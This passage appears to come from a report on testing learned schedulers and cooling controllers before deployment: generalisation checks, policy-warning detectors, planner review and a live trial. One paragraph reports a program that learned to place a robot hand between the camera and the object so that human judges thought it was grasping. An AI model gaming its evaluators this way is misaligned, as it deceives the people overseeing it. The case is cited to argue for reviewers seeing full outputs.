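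These tests should also cover longer periods and different workloads. When the Infineon team tested its policies on new product mixes, part of the improvement disappeared, and at least one mix gave slightly worse results than the dispatching rule on each measure. On a public factory model, a policy trained on 50 days of production still beat the rule over six months, but by less than in training.

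Automatic warnings are less dependable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a new policy's choices with those of a trusted one. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than a good one, using five sets of policies. Guessing would score 50%. The best results were close to 90%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one set.

Planners can notice problems that nobody thought to write down. In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable but could not list all the constraints in advance. The team regularly compared the program's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller, and several times relaxed new constraints that prohibited sensible actions the old controller had taken. In other cases, the constraints contradicted each other and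 left no permitted action.

Reviewers need to see the schedule itself, not just a summary. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be grasping it. A planner who sees only a chart of finished orders could similarly miss a job that has been waiting for weeks.

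Luo and colleagues also tested whether their prediction model had learned how the equipment behaves. The old controller had rarely changed its settings, so the model could predict energy use accurately without taking them into account. The team wrote a few dozen tests based on known relationships, for example that two chillers use more energy than one when little cooling is needed. They then relied mainly on the combined result to decide whether to use a new model.

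In the live trial, the new program and the old controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The program used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. When no action appeared safe, it returned control to the old rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A factory could run a similar trial by alternating between a learned scheduler and its usual rule, but each would need to run for more than a day at a time, because unfinished jobs carry over from one scheduler to the other.
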